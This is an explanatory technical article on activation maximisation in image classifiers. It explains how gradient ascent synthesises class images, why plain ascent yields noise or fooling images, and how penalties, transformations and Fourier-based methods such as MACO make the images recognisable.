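# Activation maximisation in image classifiers: synthesising class images and turning one class into another

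## What does it mean to optimise an image for a class?

Activation maximisation is a technique for examining a trained neural network. An optimiser keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually changes the input to raise the output of one chosen unit. In an image classifier, that unit can represent a class, such as "zebra". The result is then a class image, a synthetic picture to which the classifier gives a very high zebra score. Researchers make class images to find out what a classifier has learned about a class. The optimiser can also start from a photograph of something else, such as a horse, and the successive images then form a morph sequence from one class towards another.

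### Class scores and their gradients

An image classifier takes in an image as an array of numbers and returns a label from a fixed list. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, gives the example of a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels, which is 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255. There is no obvious way to write rules by hand that lead from these numbers to "cat", so engineers collect labelled images and adjust the weights of a general-purpose function until its answers mostly match the labels. One small classifier in the lecture takes in 3,072 numbers and puts out ten class scores, or logits, one per class. These scores can be large, small or negative, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score.

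A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a class c with score S_c, the probability is

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Activation maximisation also needs the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, finds all these rates in one backward pass.

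Training relies on the same algorithm, with the roles reversed. In training the images are fixed and the weights change, so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. In activation maximisation the weights are fixed and the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the technique, write the basic step as

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the chosen output

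and the optimiser repeats it until the output passes a threshold or a set number of steps has gone by.

*Optimizing the Input*, a University of Toronto teaching notebook, shows how quickly this works. It starts with a random image of 224 by 224 pixels and optimises it for "Samoyed", a fluffy white breed of dog, using AlexNet, a well-known classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. The Samoyed probability starts at 0.000136, passes one half by step 40 and reaches 0.997 by step 90. The picture is still disappointing, as it usually is when only the classifier's output guides the changes to the pixels.

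### From hidden units to ImageNet classes

The name "activation maximisation" comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a Université de Montréal technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009). They wanted to know what the units in the middle of a network respond to. They noted that looking for the training images that activate a unit most requires deciding how many images to keep and then guessing what those images have in common. So they instead searched all possible inputs x for the one that maximises the unit's activation h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ, where ‖x‖ is the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is a constant. Without such a constraint, the optimiser could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

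Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained without labels on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. Each run began with random pixel values, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset. They ran each unit from nine random starts and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some units in the third layer produced shapes like digits. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single optimum, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

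Four years later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier for real photographs. They had trained a convolutional network, a type of network that applies the same small filters all over an image, on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. Since the training used labels, they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class. To make a class image they looked for the image I that maximises

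S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The first term is the class score. The second is a penalty on large pixel values, and the constant λ sets its strength.

They started from the zero image, in which every value is 0. The average of all the training images had been subtracted from each image before it entered the network, so the zero image represented the average image, not a black one. After the optimisation, they added the average back to make the result viewable. The penalty therefore pulls every pixel towards the average, and a pixel moves away only if the gain in score outweighs the added penalty. This makes the penalty a simple prior, an assumption about what images look like that constrains the optimiser. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic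 places.

### A classifier with four pixels

The whole procedure can be worked out by hand for a four-pixel image and a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let the weights for one class be w = (3, −1, 0, 2), so that S = w·x = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₄. Brightening the first pixel raises the score strongly, brightening the second lowers it, and changing the third has no effect. As before, zero means average brightness.

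With λ = 0.5, the objective is w·x − 0.5‖x‖² and its gradient is w − x. At the zero image the gradient is w, so a step of size 0.1 moves the image to 0.1w. The gradient there is 0.9w, so the second step adds 0.09w.

| | Image | Score | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2) | 1.40 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| After step 2 | (0.57, −0.19, 0, 0.38) | 2.66 | 0.25 | 2.41 |
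| Optimum | (3, −1, 0, 2) | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so after 44 steps the image is within one per cent of the optimum. Setting the gradient to zero, w − 2λx = 0, gives the optimum x* = w/(2λ), which equals w when λ = 0.5. The optimal image for a linear classifier therefore has the same pattern as its weights, and λ affects only the contrast. With no penalty there is no optimum, because every step adds another 1.4 to the score without limit. Fixing the norm, as Erhan and colleagues did, leads to the same pattern. They pointed out that the best input for a unit in a network's first layer is proportional to the unit's filter.

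Teachers call such a weight pattern a template, because the score measures how well the image matches it. A template need not look like any member of the class. The "horse" template in the Stanford course notes *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) seems to have two heads, because the training photographs show horses facing both left and right and a linear classifier has only one template to cover both.

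A deep network is nearly linear close to any given image, though not overall. Simonyan and colleagues write the score near an image I₀ as approximately w·I + b, where w is now the gradient at I₀ and b is a constant. Gradient ascent in a deep network therefore repeats the four-pixel calculation with a template that changes whenever the image does. Unlike in the linear case, no formula gives the optimum, and the optimiser finds a local one that may depend on the starting image.

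### The score or the probability?

Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise the class score rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. In the earlier example with scores 2, 1 and 0, raising the first score to 3 lifts its class's probability from 0.67 to 0.84. Leaving it at 2 and lowering each of the others by 1 has the same effect, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

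Suppose the four-pixel classifier has one rival class, with weights v = (3, 1, 0, 0). At the zero image both classes have a probability of one half, and the gradient of the logarithm of the first class's probability is half of w − v, or (0, −1, 0, 1). The first pixel has the largest weight in the class's own score, but it has the same weight in the rival's, so brightening it doesn't change the probability. Maximising the score therefore makes this pixel the brightest in the image, while maximising the probability leaves it at average brightness. A feature that two classes share can thus appear in a class image made from the score but be missing from one made from the probability (provided that training put the shared feature into the weights).

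It is less clear whether this is why the score gives better pictures. Simonyan and colleagues tried the probability, found the results "not visually prominent", and took that as confirmation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on the technique, also reports better-looking images from the score, but says the reason may be that softmax is hard to optimise through. The formulas lend this some support, because the gradient of a probability contains the probability as a factor, as Nguyen and colleagues show. The Toronto Samoyed began at a probability of 0.000136, so its first step would be more than 7,000 times smaller than with the logarithm of the probability, where the factor drops out.

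If that were the whole explanation, switching to the logarithm should fix the problem, but the evidence is mixed. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent reformulation did not seem to help. Nguyen and colleagues say the logarithm works well, but their method also used a strong learned model of what images look like. Both reports are practitioners' impressions rather than controlled comparisons, so I would not put much weight on either.

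Maximising the score for one class does not stop the scores of other classes from rising too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the two African antelopes look alike. Such an image may fail to show what is distinctive about a hartebeest. The score is still a common target. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) maximises it to inspect networks that classify tissue samples. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) estimates how much a model has learned about a class from the score that an optimised image reaches after a fixed number of steps, and does not use the image itself.

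### Morphology and cues

Zebras and horses both have a barrel-shaped body, four long legs, hooves, a long head and a mane along the neck. These features and the stripes are all part of the zebra's class morphology, the overall form of the class's members: their parts, proportions and arrangement, including what they share with other classes. A discriminative cue is any feature that helps to tell one class from the others. Stripes are an excellent cue for separating zebras from horses, but four legs are not, because both animals have them. If most of the zebras in the training set stand in dry savannah and most of the horses in green paddocks, the colour of the grass is also a cue, even though it is not part of the animal.

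The central question about class images is whether they show an object's form or only a cue for it. An image of a complete striped animal would suggest that the classifier has learned something of the zebra's form, while an image filled with stripes would suggest that it has learned a cue. Both images might get equally high zebra scores.

Simonyan and colleagues support both readings. They present their class images as showing "the notion of the class" that the network has captured. Later in the paper, they use gradients to locate objects in photographs, but warn that the gradient may pick out only the most discriminative part of an object, so they use a separate colour-based method to recover the rest. Activation maximisation can also produce cues from outside the object. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions in a network's internal activations that stand for concepts such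 as "boat" or "horse". Directions found by training a classifier produced images of boats with more water, cars with more road and horses with more grass or hay than directions found with the help of image segmentation.

A high score is weak evidence of either kind of learning, because an optimiser can sometimes raise it without visibly changing the image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier assigns it to a different class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial training as generating such examples throughout training and adding them to the training data with their correct labels, so that these small changes no longer alter the assigned class.

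## Why does plain gradient ascent produce noise?

Plain gradient ascent usually produces an image that looks like television static. In an example from their survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and raised the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet, without any prior. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only noise, with colour changing abruptly from one pixel to the next.

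### Fooling images

The same three researchers had come across the problem years earlier. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had hoped for recognisable pictures, but got pictures that people cannot recognise and that a classifier assigns to a familiar class with high probability. They introduced the term "fooling images" for these pictures.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested AlexNet and LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two of its three methods used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image so far for each class, makes a random change to one of them, and keeps the new version if the network scores it higher than the current best for any class. One variant changed pixel values independently. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, so one change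 to the formula altered many pixels at once and tended to create stripes, symmetry and repetition. The third method was gradient ascent on the class's probability, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise.

| Method | Confidence of LeNet (digits) | Confidence of AlexNet (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, independent pixels | Median 99.99% after 200 generations | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but at least 99% for 45 classes |
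| Evolution, regular patterns | Median 99.99% after 200 generations | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| Gradient ascent | – | 99.99% for the classes shown |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence is 60.3 per cent on 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and 86.7 per cent on those it classifies correctly, according to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015).

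The regular patterns often contain cues for the class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart, not everything typical of it. But a fooling image doesn't need a regular pattern. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from images of random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. On average, 75.3 per cent of these steps succeeded. The rate was 100 per cent for frogs and trucks and 24.7 per cent for airplanes, the hardest class. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the geometric patterns came from the search procedure Nguyen and colleagues had used.

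Training the classifier to reject such images has not reliably stopped them from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues added their regular patterns to the training data as an extra class and retrained the network. On the digits, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class. People had made these pictures with the same kind of formula, and the network had apparently learned to detect the formula's style. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that rejected random noise without error, but a single gradient step from the noise could still fool it.

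### How small changes add up

A single step can do so much because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, like that of the four-pixel classifier. Suppose the optimiser changes every input value by the same small amount e, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total rise is

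e × Σ|w_i| = e × n × m

where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the values run from 0 to 1, then e = 2/255 is two brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the score rises by 150,528 × 2/255 × 0.01, or about 11.8. That is enough to lift a class from a probability of 0.000136, where the Toronto Samoyed began, to about 0.95, provided the other scores stay the same.

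Random pixel changes of the same size barely affect the score, because roughly half of them lower it and offset the rest. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the typical effect is e × 0.01 × √n, or about 0.03. This fits the poor results of independent-pixel evolution on ImageNet. Evolution had to find the right signs by trial and error, whereas the gradient gives the sign for every pixel at once.

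A clearly visible change could also raise the score by 11.8, but it would take the image much further from where it started. If each change were half the brightness range, the optimiser would need to alter about 2,361 values, roughly the number in a 28 by 28 pixel colour patch. The squared distance from the starting image would be about 590, compared with 9.3 for the tiny changes spread over the whole picture. Gradient ascent spreads the change out because it follows the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest per unit of distance.

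Gradient ascent can also move neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, because nothing in the objective ties a pixel to its neighbours. Consider two neighbours with weights 0.01 and −0.01. In a photograph they usually have nearly the same brightness, so their contributions nearly cancel and the pair has little effect on the classifier's answers during training. But the optimiser can brighten the first and darken the second, and both changes raise the score. Even a simple linear classifier can have weights of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, and the signs of its weights formed a pattern that people could not readily connect with either digit.

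Deep networks are only approximately linear, and how far the approximation holds is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its altered version lie in a region where the network behaves as one linear function, and found that they did not. The network was also markedly less linear in the direction given by the signs of the gradient than in a random direction. This counts against using one linear formula for the whole step. It matters less for the accumulation argument, because gradient ascent computes a new gradient after each step and can add up many small gains along a curved path.

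### Noise that the score ignores

Some of the noise in a class image may be left over from the starting image. The third pixel of the four-pixel classifier had a weight of zero. If that pixel starts at a random value, gradient ascent without a penalty never changes it. A layer with more inputs than outputs has many directions like this, in which changes to several inputs cancel out and leave the layer's output unchanged. Together these directions form the layer's null space. For a one-layer classifier with 784 pixels and ten outputs, the null space has at least 774 dimensions.

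In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) use null spaces to construct images that produce chosen class probabilities. They work backwards from those probabilities, calculating for each layer an input that produces the required output. At every layer they add a random vector from the null space, which changes the image but not the network's output. This requires linear layers and activation functions that can be inverted. For other networks, they start from a random image and use a root-finding algorithm to adjust it until the output matches the target.

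They tried the backward method on digit classifiers with one, two and six layers, and the root-finding method on two vision transformers, a newer type of network. The better transformer classified 99.8 per cent of the validation digits correctly. Every image they present has a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for each other digit. The images from the one-layer network somewhat resemble digits, while those from the deeper networks and the transformers look random.

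Pattichis and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity of the networks. Their methods also add randomness to the images, through the null-space vectors or the random start, which partly explains why the images look random. The experiment shows that handwritten-digit classifiers, at least, can classify noisy images with near certainty, but it doesn't show that these networks respond only to noise.

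### The space a classifier gives to a class

If a noisy image can belong to a class, so can a great many others. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was the root of the problem: a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, and the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure these regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9:

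PM = {x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c|x) > 0.9}

D is the number of input values, each between 0 and 1. To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and apply gradient ascent to the logarithm of the class's probability. After each step they clip values to the range 0 to 1, stopping once the probability exceeds the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times per class.

They then calculate the participation ratio of the sampled images. This begins with the covariance matrix, which records how the pixel values vary together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, ..., λ_D give the variance along D perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio is

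d = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²

If the variance is equal in two directions and zero in all the others, the ratio is 2. Adding a third direction with a tenth of the variance of either raises the ratio only to about 2.2. The ratio is therefore a soft count of the directions in which the images vary substantially.

| Model | Input values | Ratio for sampled images | Ratio for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
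| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size input | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The first two are ordinary classifiers, and for ImageNet the threshold was 0.8. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and it gives a similarity between an image and any text instead of a probability. Its threshold was a similarity of 0.6, about twice what real photographs reach for a simple description. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues optimised images for the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The participation ratio was statistically indistinguishable from that for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the images looked like noise. We can therefore infer little from a high ratio about what CLIP has learned about bedrooms, since a meaningless prompt gives a similar one.

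These results suggest a geometric reason for the noise. If a class's region comes close to almost every point in image space, an optimiser that starts from noise reaches it after moving only a very short distance, and nothing drives it further. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional image space. Directions the ellipsoid does not span contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. For CIFAR-10, this contribution falls from about 510 when d is 10 to 2 when d is 3,060.

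### Eighteen networks compared

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly when attack algorithms may change each input value by up to 8/255. The participation ratio tended to fall as robust accuracy rose. For the most robust networks, it averaged about 250 across the ten classes, still far above the roughly 10 for natural images. Thirteen ImageNet networks, tested on nine classes, followed the same trend.

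The squared distance from the random start to the finished image also changed, from close to zero for the networks with the highest ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. Two random noise images are about 512 apart on this scale, so the optimiser had to change the image thoroughly for the networks with the lowest ratios.

Only the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks produced recognisable images. A network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its images still looked like noise. A network with 60 per cent produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of 307 and 289, and one with 71 per cent produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. On ImageNet, lower ratios went with distinct textures and parts of objects.

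### What the dimension estimates can show

The figures for ordinary classifiers may mostly describe the noise from which the optimiser started. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited sample lowers the participation ratio. When the data include every pixel, the relation is approximately

1/estimate = 1/number of samples + 1/true value

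By this formula, a million unoptimised images of uniform noise would give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values for the two ordinary classifiers. An optimiser that barely changes the image would preserve the variance of the starting noise, so the ratio is weak evidence about the rest of the region. The region also contains photographs that the classifier confidently recognises, which this sampling method would be very unlikely to find.

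The participation ratio measures spread, not volume, so a high ratio does not establish that the region is large either. Two points on each axis of a 3,072-dimensional space, all at the same distance from the centre, have a ratio of 3,072 and no volume. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and infer that classifiers confidently accept exponentially more images than people do, but the ratio alone does not establish this. The figure for natural images comes from photographs in a dataset, which leaves out other images that people would accept, so it does not directly measure human perception either.

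A second estimate uses the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample, which are almost equal in a space of many dimensions. It gave a dimension of at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and about 20 for natural images. The classifier's figure is a lower bound because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimates were still rising at a million samples.

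The comparison between networks is stronger evidence than the absolute figures. All the runs began with the same kind of noise, so the starting images cannot explain the differences, and a million samples are enough to estimate a ratio of 250. The comparison still shows only a correlation, because the networks differ in more than their robustness, and the more robust ones sometimes needed added noise or momentum for the optimisation to succeed.

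An earlier study with a different method supports the idea that a class's region is easy to reach from almost any image. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training photographs of other classes rather than noise, and optimised them only within a random slice of image space. They increased its number of dimensions until the target class reached a probability of one half. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, fewer than 72 random directions were enough for every class, which puts the effective dimension of each region above 3,000.

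But Fort and colleagues found that networks more robust to random noise and common image corruptions had regions of higher, not lower, dimension. They measured dimension differently and did not test worst-case changes, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Low dimension may be associated only with resistance to worst-case changes, or the two methods may measure different properties of the same regions.

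## How do constraints on the image make the class recognisable?

Gradient ascent produces recognisable class images once researchers limit the changes the optimiser can make. *Feature Visualization* arranges these limits by strength, from none to searching a dataset for real photographs with high scores. Stronger limits make the images more realistic but make it harder to tell what came from the classifier. Weaker limits rely on facts true of almost any photograph, such as that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Unlike generators trained on photographs, they contain no information about what any particular object looks like.

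### Penalties and blurring

The squared-pixel penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used is one such limit. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, turned it into an operation that follows each gradient step:

new image = r(old image + step size × gradient)

Here r is any operation that makes an image slightly more regular. For the squared-pixel penalty, r multiplies every pixel by a number just below one, such as 0.9999. This shrinks large values by more than small ones, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.

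A penalty on the sum of squared pixel values does not measure abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For example, a row of eight pixels that alternates between +1 and −1 is typical of noise, while a row with four pixels at +1 followed by four at −1 contains a single edge. The squares add up to 8 in both rows, so the penalty is the same.

Total variation, a penalty on the differences between neighbours, separates the two. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, write it, apart from a scaling constant, as

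TV(x) = Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2)

where v is the row and u the column. With β = 2, the alternating row has a penalty of 7 × 2² = 28 and the edge a penalty of 4.

The exponent β controls how much larger the penalty is for a sharp edge than for a gradual change. With β = 1, a rise of 2 has the same penalty whether it happens in one jump or in four steps of 0.5. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left isolated spikes in their images. With β = 2, the jump has a penalty of 4 and the gradual rise a penalty of only 1, so the optimiser spreads changes out. This removes the spikes but makes the picture blurrier.

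A hard maximum and a penalty also limit the pixel values. The penalty grows with the sixth power of the magnitude of a pixel's value, so doubling the value multiplies the penalty by 64. The penalty was needed because pixels tended to saturate with the maximum alone.

Yosinski and colleagues blur the image between gradient steps instead. A simple blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One blur reduces the alternating row to zero away from its ends. The edge survives, but the values of its two middle pixels shrink from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as penalising each pattern in the image according to its frequency, or how rapidly it alternates between light and dark. Since real edges also contain high frequencies, the blur weakens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves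 edges, helps slightly.

Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative hypothesis for why fine patterns need such treatment. In one experiment, the five filters in a network's first layer that respond to the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. The weights leaving the fine-edge filters may have to be larger for both groups to influence the next layer. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights, so it would add too much fine detail to the image.

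Even a smooth image can have faint patterns all over it, because almost every pixel can add a little to the score. To clear the background, Yosinski and colleagues set some pixels to zero, choosing either those with the smallest values or those that contribute least to the score. They estimate a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient in each colour channel and adding the three results.

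They then tried 300 random combinations of these operations and chose four by looking at the results. The best single setting used very weak pixel decay and a blur about one pixel wide every four steps, and did not clear the background. They report that a viewer can nearly always guess the class from a set of such images. But they selected the published images for being interpretable, and did not test the claim with other people.

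Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a small test with 13 people. It used photographs reconstructed from the information that different layers of AlexNet retain about them, rather than class images. Participants saw two reconstructions made with different amounts of regularisation and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularisation was better than none at every layer tested, and strong regularisation was much better for very deep layers.

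Their class images for "black swan", "goose", "tree frog" and "cheeseburger" contain several recognisable parts and sometimes whole instances. The parts are often "fragmented and scrambled", which they attribute to the classifier tolerating changes in pose and hidden parts. This scrambling matters because class morphology includes how the parts fit together. A smoothness penalty can make a feather or a patch of frog skin visible, but it doesn't constrain where either appears on the animal.

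### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

A picture of a frog still shows a frog after it moves a few pixels to the left. Noise often raises the score only when each pixel lines up with a particular part of the network. Researchers therefore maximise the average score over random transformations τ:

E_τ[S_c(τ(x))]

where E_τ denotes the average. The optimiser doesn't calculate this average exactly, but draws a new transformation at each step.

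For a linear classifier, averaging the class score over shifts of the image is equivalent to averaging shifted copies of the template. If the weights alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, the template and a copy shifted by one pixel cancel out, so an alternating image no longer raises the average score. Broad patches of positive or negative weights mostly remain. In a deep network the gradient also changes with every shift, so the equivalence is only approximate.

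Shifting the image also corrects for a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* shows that this pattern arises because many layers in convolutional networks compute an output only at every second or fourth position. Mahendran and Vedaldi shift the image by up to about a quarter of the spacing between positions in the layer they are studying. For AlexNet's class scores, the spacing is 32 pixels, so they shift the image by at most seven. The shifts give the "tree frog" image larger and crisper structures.

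*Feature Visualization* uses a longer sequence. At each of 2,560 steps, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) adds random colour changes and noise, because a picture of a bird should still match the word "bird" after any of these changes.

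Each transformation works against patterns that depend on an exact position, size, angle or colour, but none favours an object over a texture. A picture covered in leopard spots will keep its class activation after a shift or a small rotation at least as well as a picture of one leopard.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark bands. The Fourier transform calculates each wave's strength (its magnitude) and the position of its bands (its phase). In photographs, waves with wide bands are much stronger than those with narrow bands.

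*Feature Visualization* optimises these waves rather than the pixels. It writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, z contains the numbers that the optimiser changes, and w multiplies each of them by a fixed amount that is larger for broad waves. The factor w affects a plain gradient step twice, once in the gradient for z and again when z is converted back into an image. If w is ten times as large for a broad wave as for a fine one, equal gradients move the broad wave 100 times as far.

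The Fourier method excludes no image and leaves the optima unchanged. It changes only the optimiser's route, though that may determine which local optimum it reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method just speeds up the search. Plain gradient ascent keeps improving over exponentially more steps, so it might eventually reach the same result. On the other hand, the Fourier method reduces noise even without any other constraint.

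The method works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, the fine waves were much stronger than in ImageNet photographs. Their own method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the magnitude r of every wave at its average across a large set of photographs. The optimiser can change only the phases φ:

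φ* = argmax E_τ[S_c(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Fel and colleagues optimise the phase because perception research suggests that people recognise objects mainly by phase, not magnitude. An edge, for example, appears where many waves line up. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm of the image, so MACO needs no separate penalty on pixel values. It runs for 256 steps, using random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average and adding a small amount of random noise.

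They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct optimisation of pixels, using 500 class images. They used the network's internal activations to measure the distance between a class image and photographs of the class. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of synthetic images with a set of photographs using the activations of a separate network. Lower is better for both measures. Finally, they gave the images to six other classifiers and recorded how often each returned the intended class.

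| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Accuracy of six other classifiers | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| | Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

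The improvement in FID is modest, especially for ResNetV2. The results from other classifiers are more striking, and they show that the images do not depend on the quirks of a single network. But classifiers trained to predict the same labels may rely on the same cues, so these results don't establish that the images capture an object's form.

Fel and colleagues also removed parts of MACO one by one, using FlexiViT. With the fixed magnitudes, crops and noise, the FID was 208. It rose to 299 without the crops, and to 325 without the noise as well. The Fourier method without any transformations scored 313, so fixing the magnitudes alone did not improve on it by this measure. The class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7 as the crops and noise were removed. The more realistic images therefore had lower class scores, as one would expect if noisy patterns in the image are an easy way to raise the score.

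In one test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would get the higher class score. Some saw class images for guidance and others saw none. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 or 2.5, depending on whether the less important areas were faded out. Images from the Fourier method gave no statistically significant benefit. But Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a classifier relies on an unnatural pattern, an accurate class image may have to look unnatural too.

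### Building an image from coarse and fine layers

Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS), which Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, apply to CLIP, relies on a different description of an image. It treats the image as a stack of layers, from a single coloured cell up to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each round of the optimisation has four steps:

1. The program enlarges every layer P_r to full size, adds the layers together and converts the sum into pixel values between 0 and 1 with I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)). The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1.
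2. It makes 32 copies of the image, each with a random shift of up to 56 pixels in each direction and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Three CLIP models convert each copy into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compare it with the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".
4. The program averages the gradients over the copies and models and updates all the layers at once.

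After 100 rounds the image is finished. Google's earlier Deep Dream, by contrast, worked through the scales one after another.

Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why this prevents noise, but the eight-pixel row offers a partial explanation. Suppose the layers have one, two, four and eight cells, and each cell adds its value to every pixel it covers. A cell's gradient is then the sum of its pixels' gradients. If every pixel has a gradient of +1, the cells have gradients of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a step of size s brightens every pixel by 15s. If the gradient is +1 for the left half and −1 for the right, it cancels in the one-cell layer but not in the others, and each pixel changes by 7s. An alternating gradient cancels in every layer except the finest, so each pixel changes by only s. Noise is still possible here too, because the finest layer alone can represent any image, but it develops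 more slowly than broad shapes.

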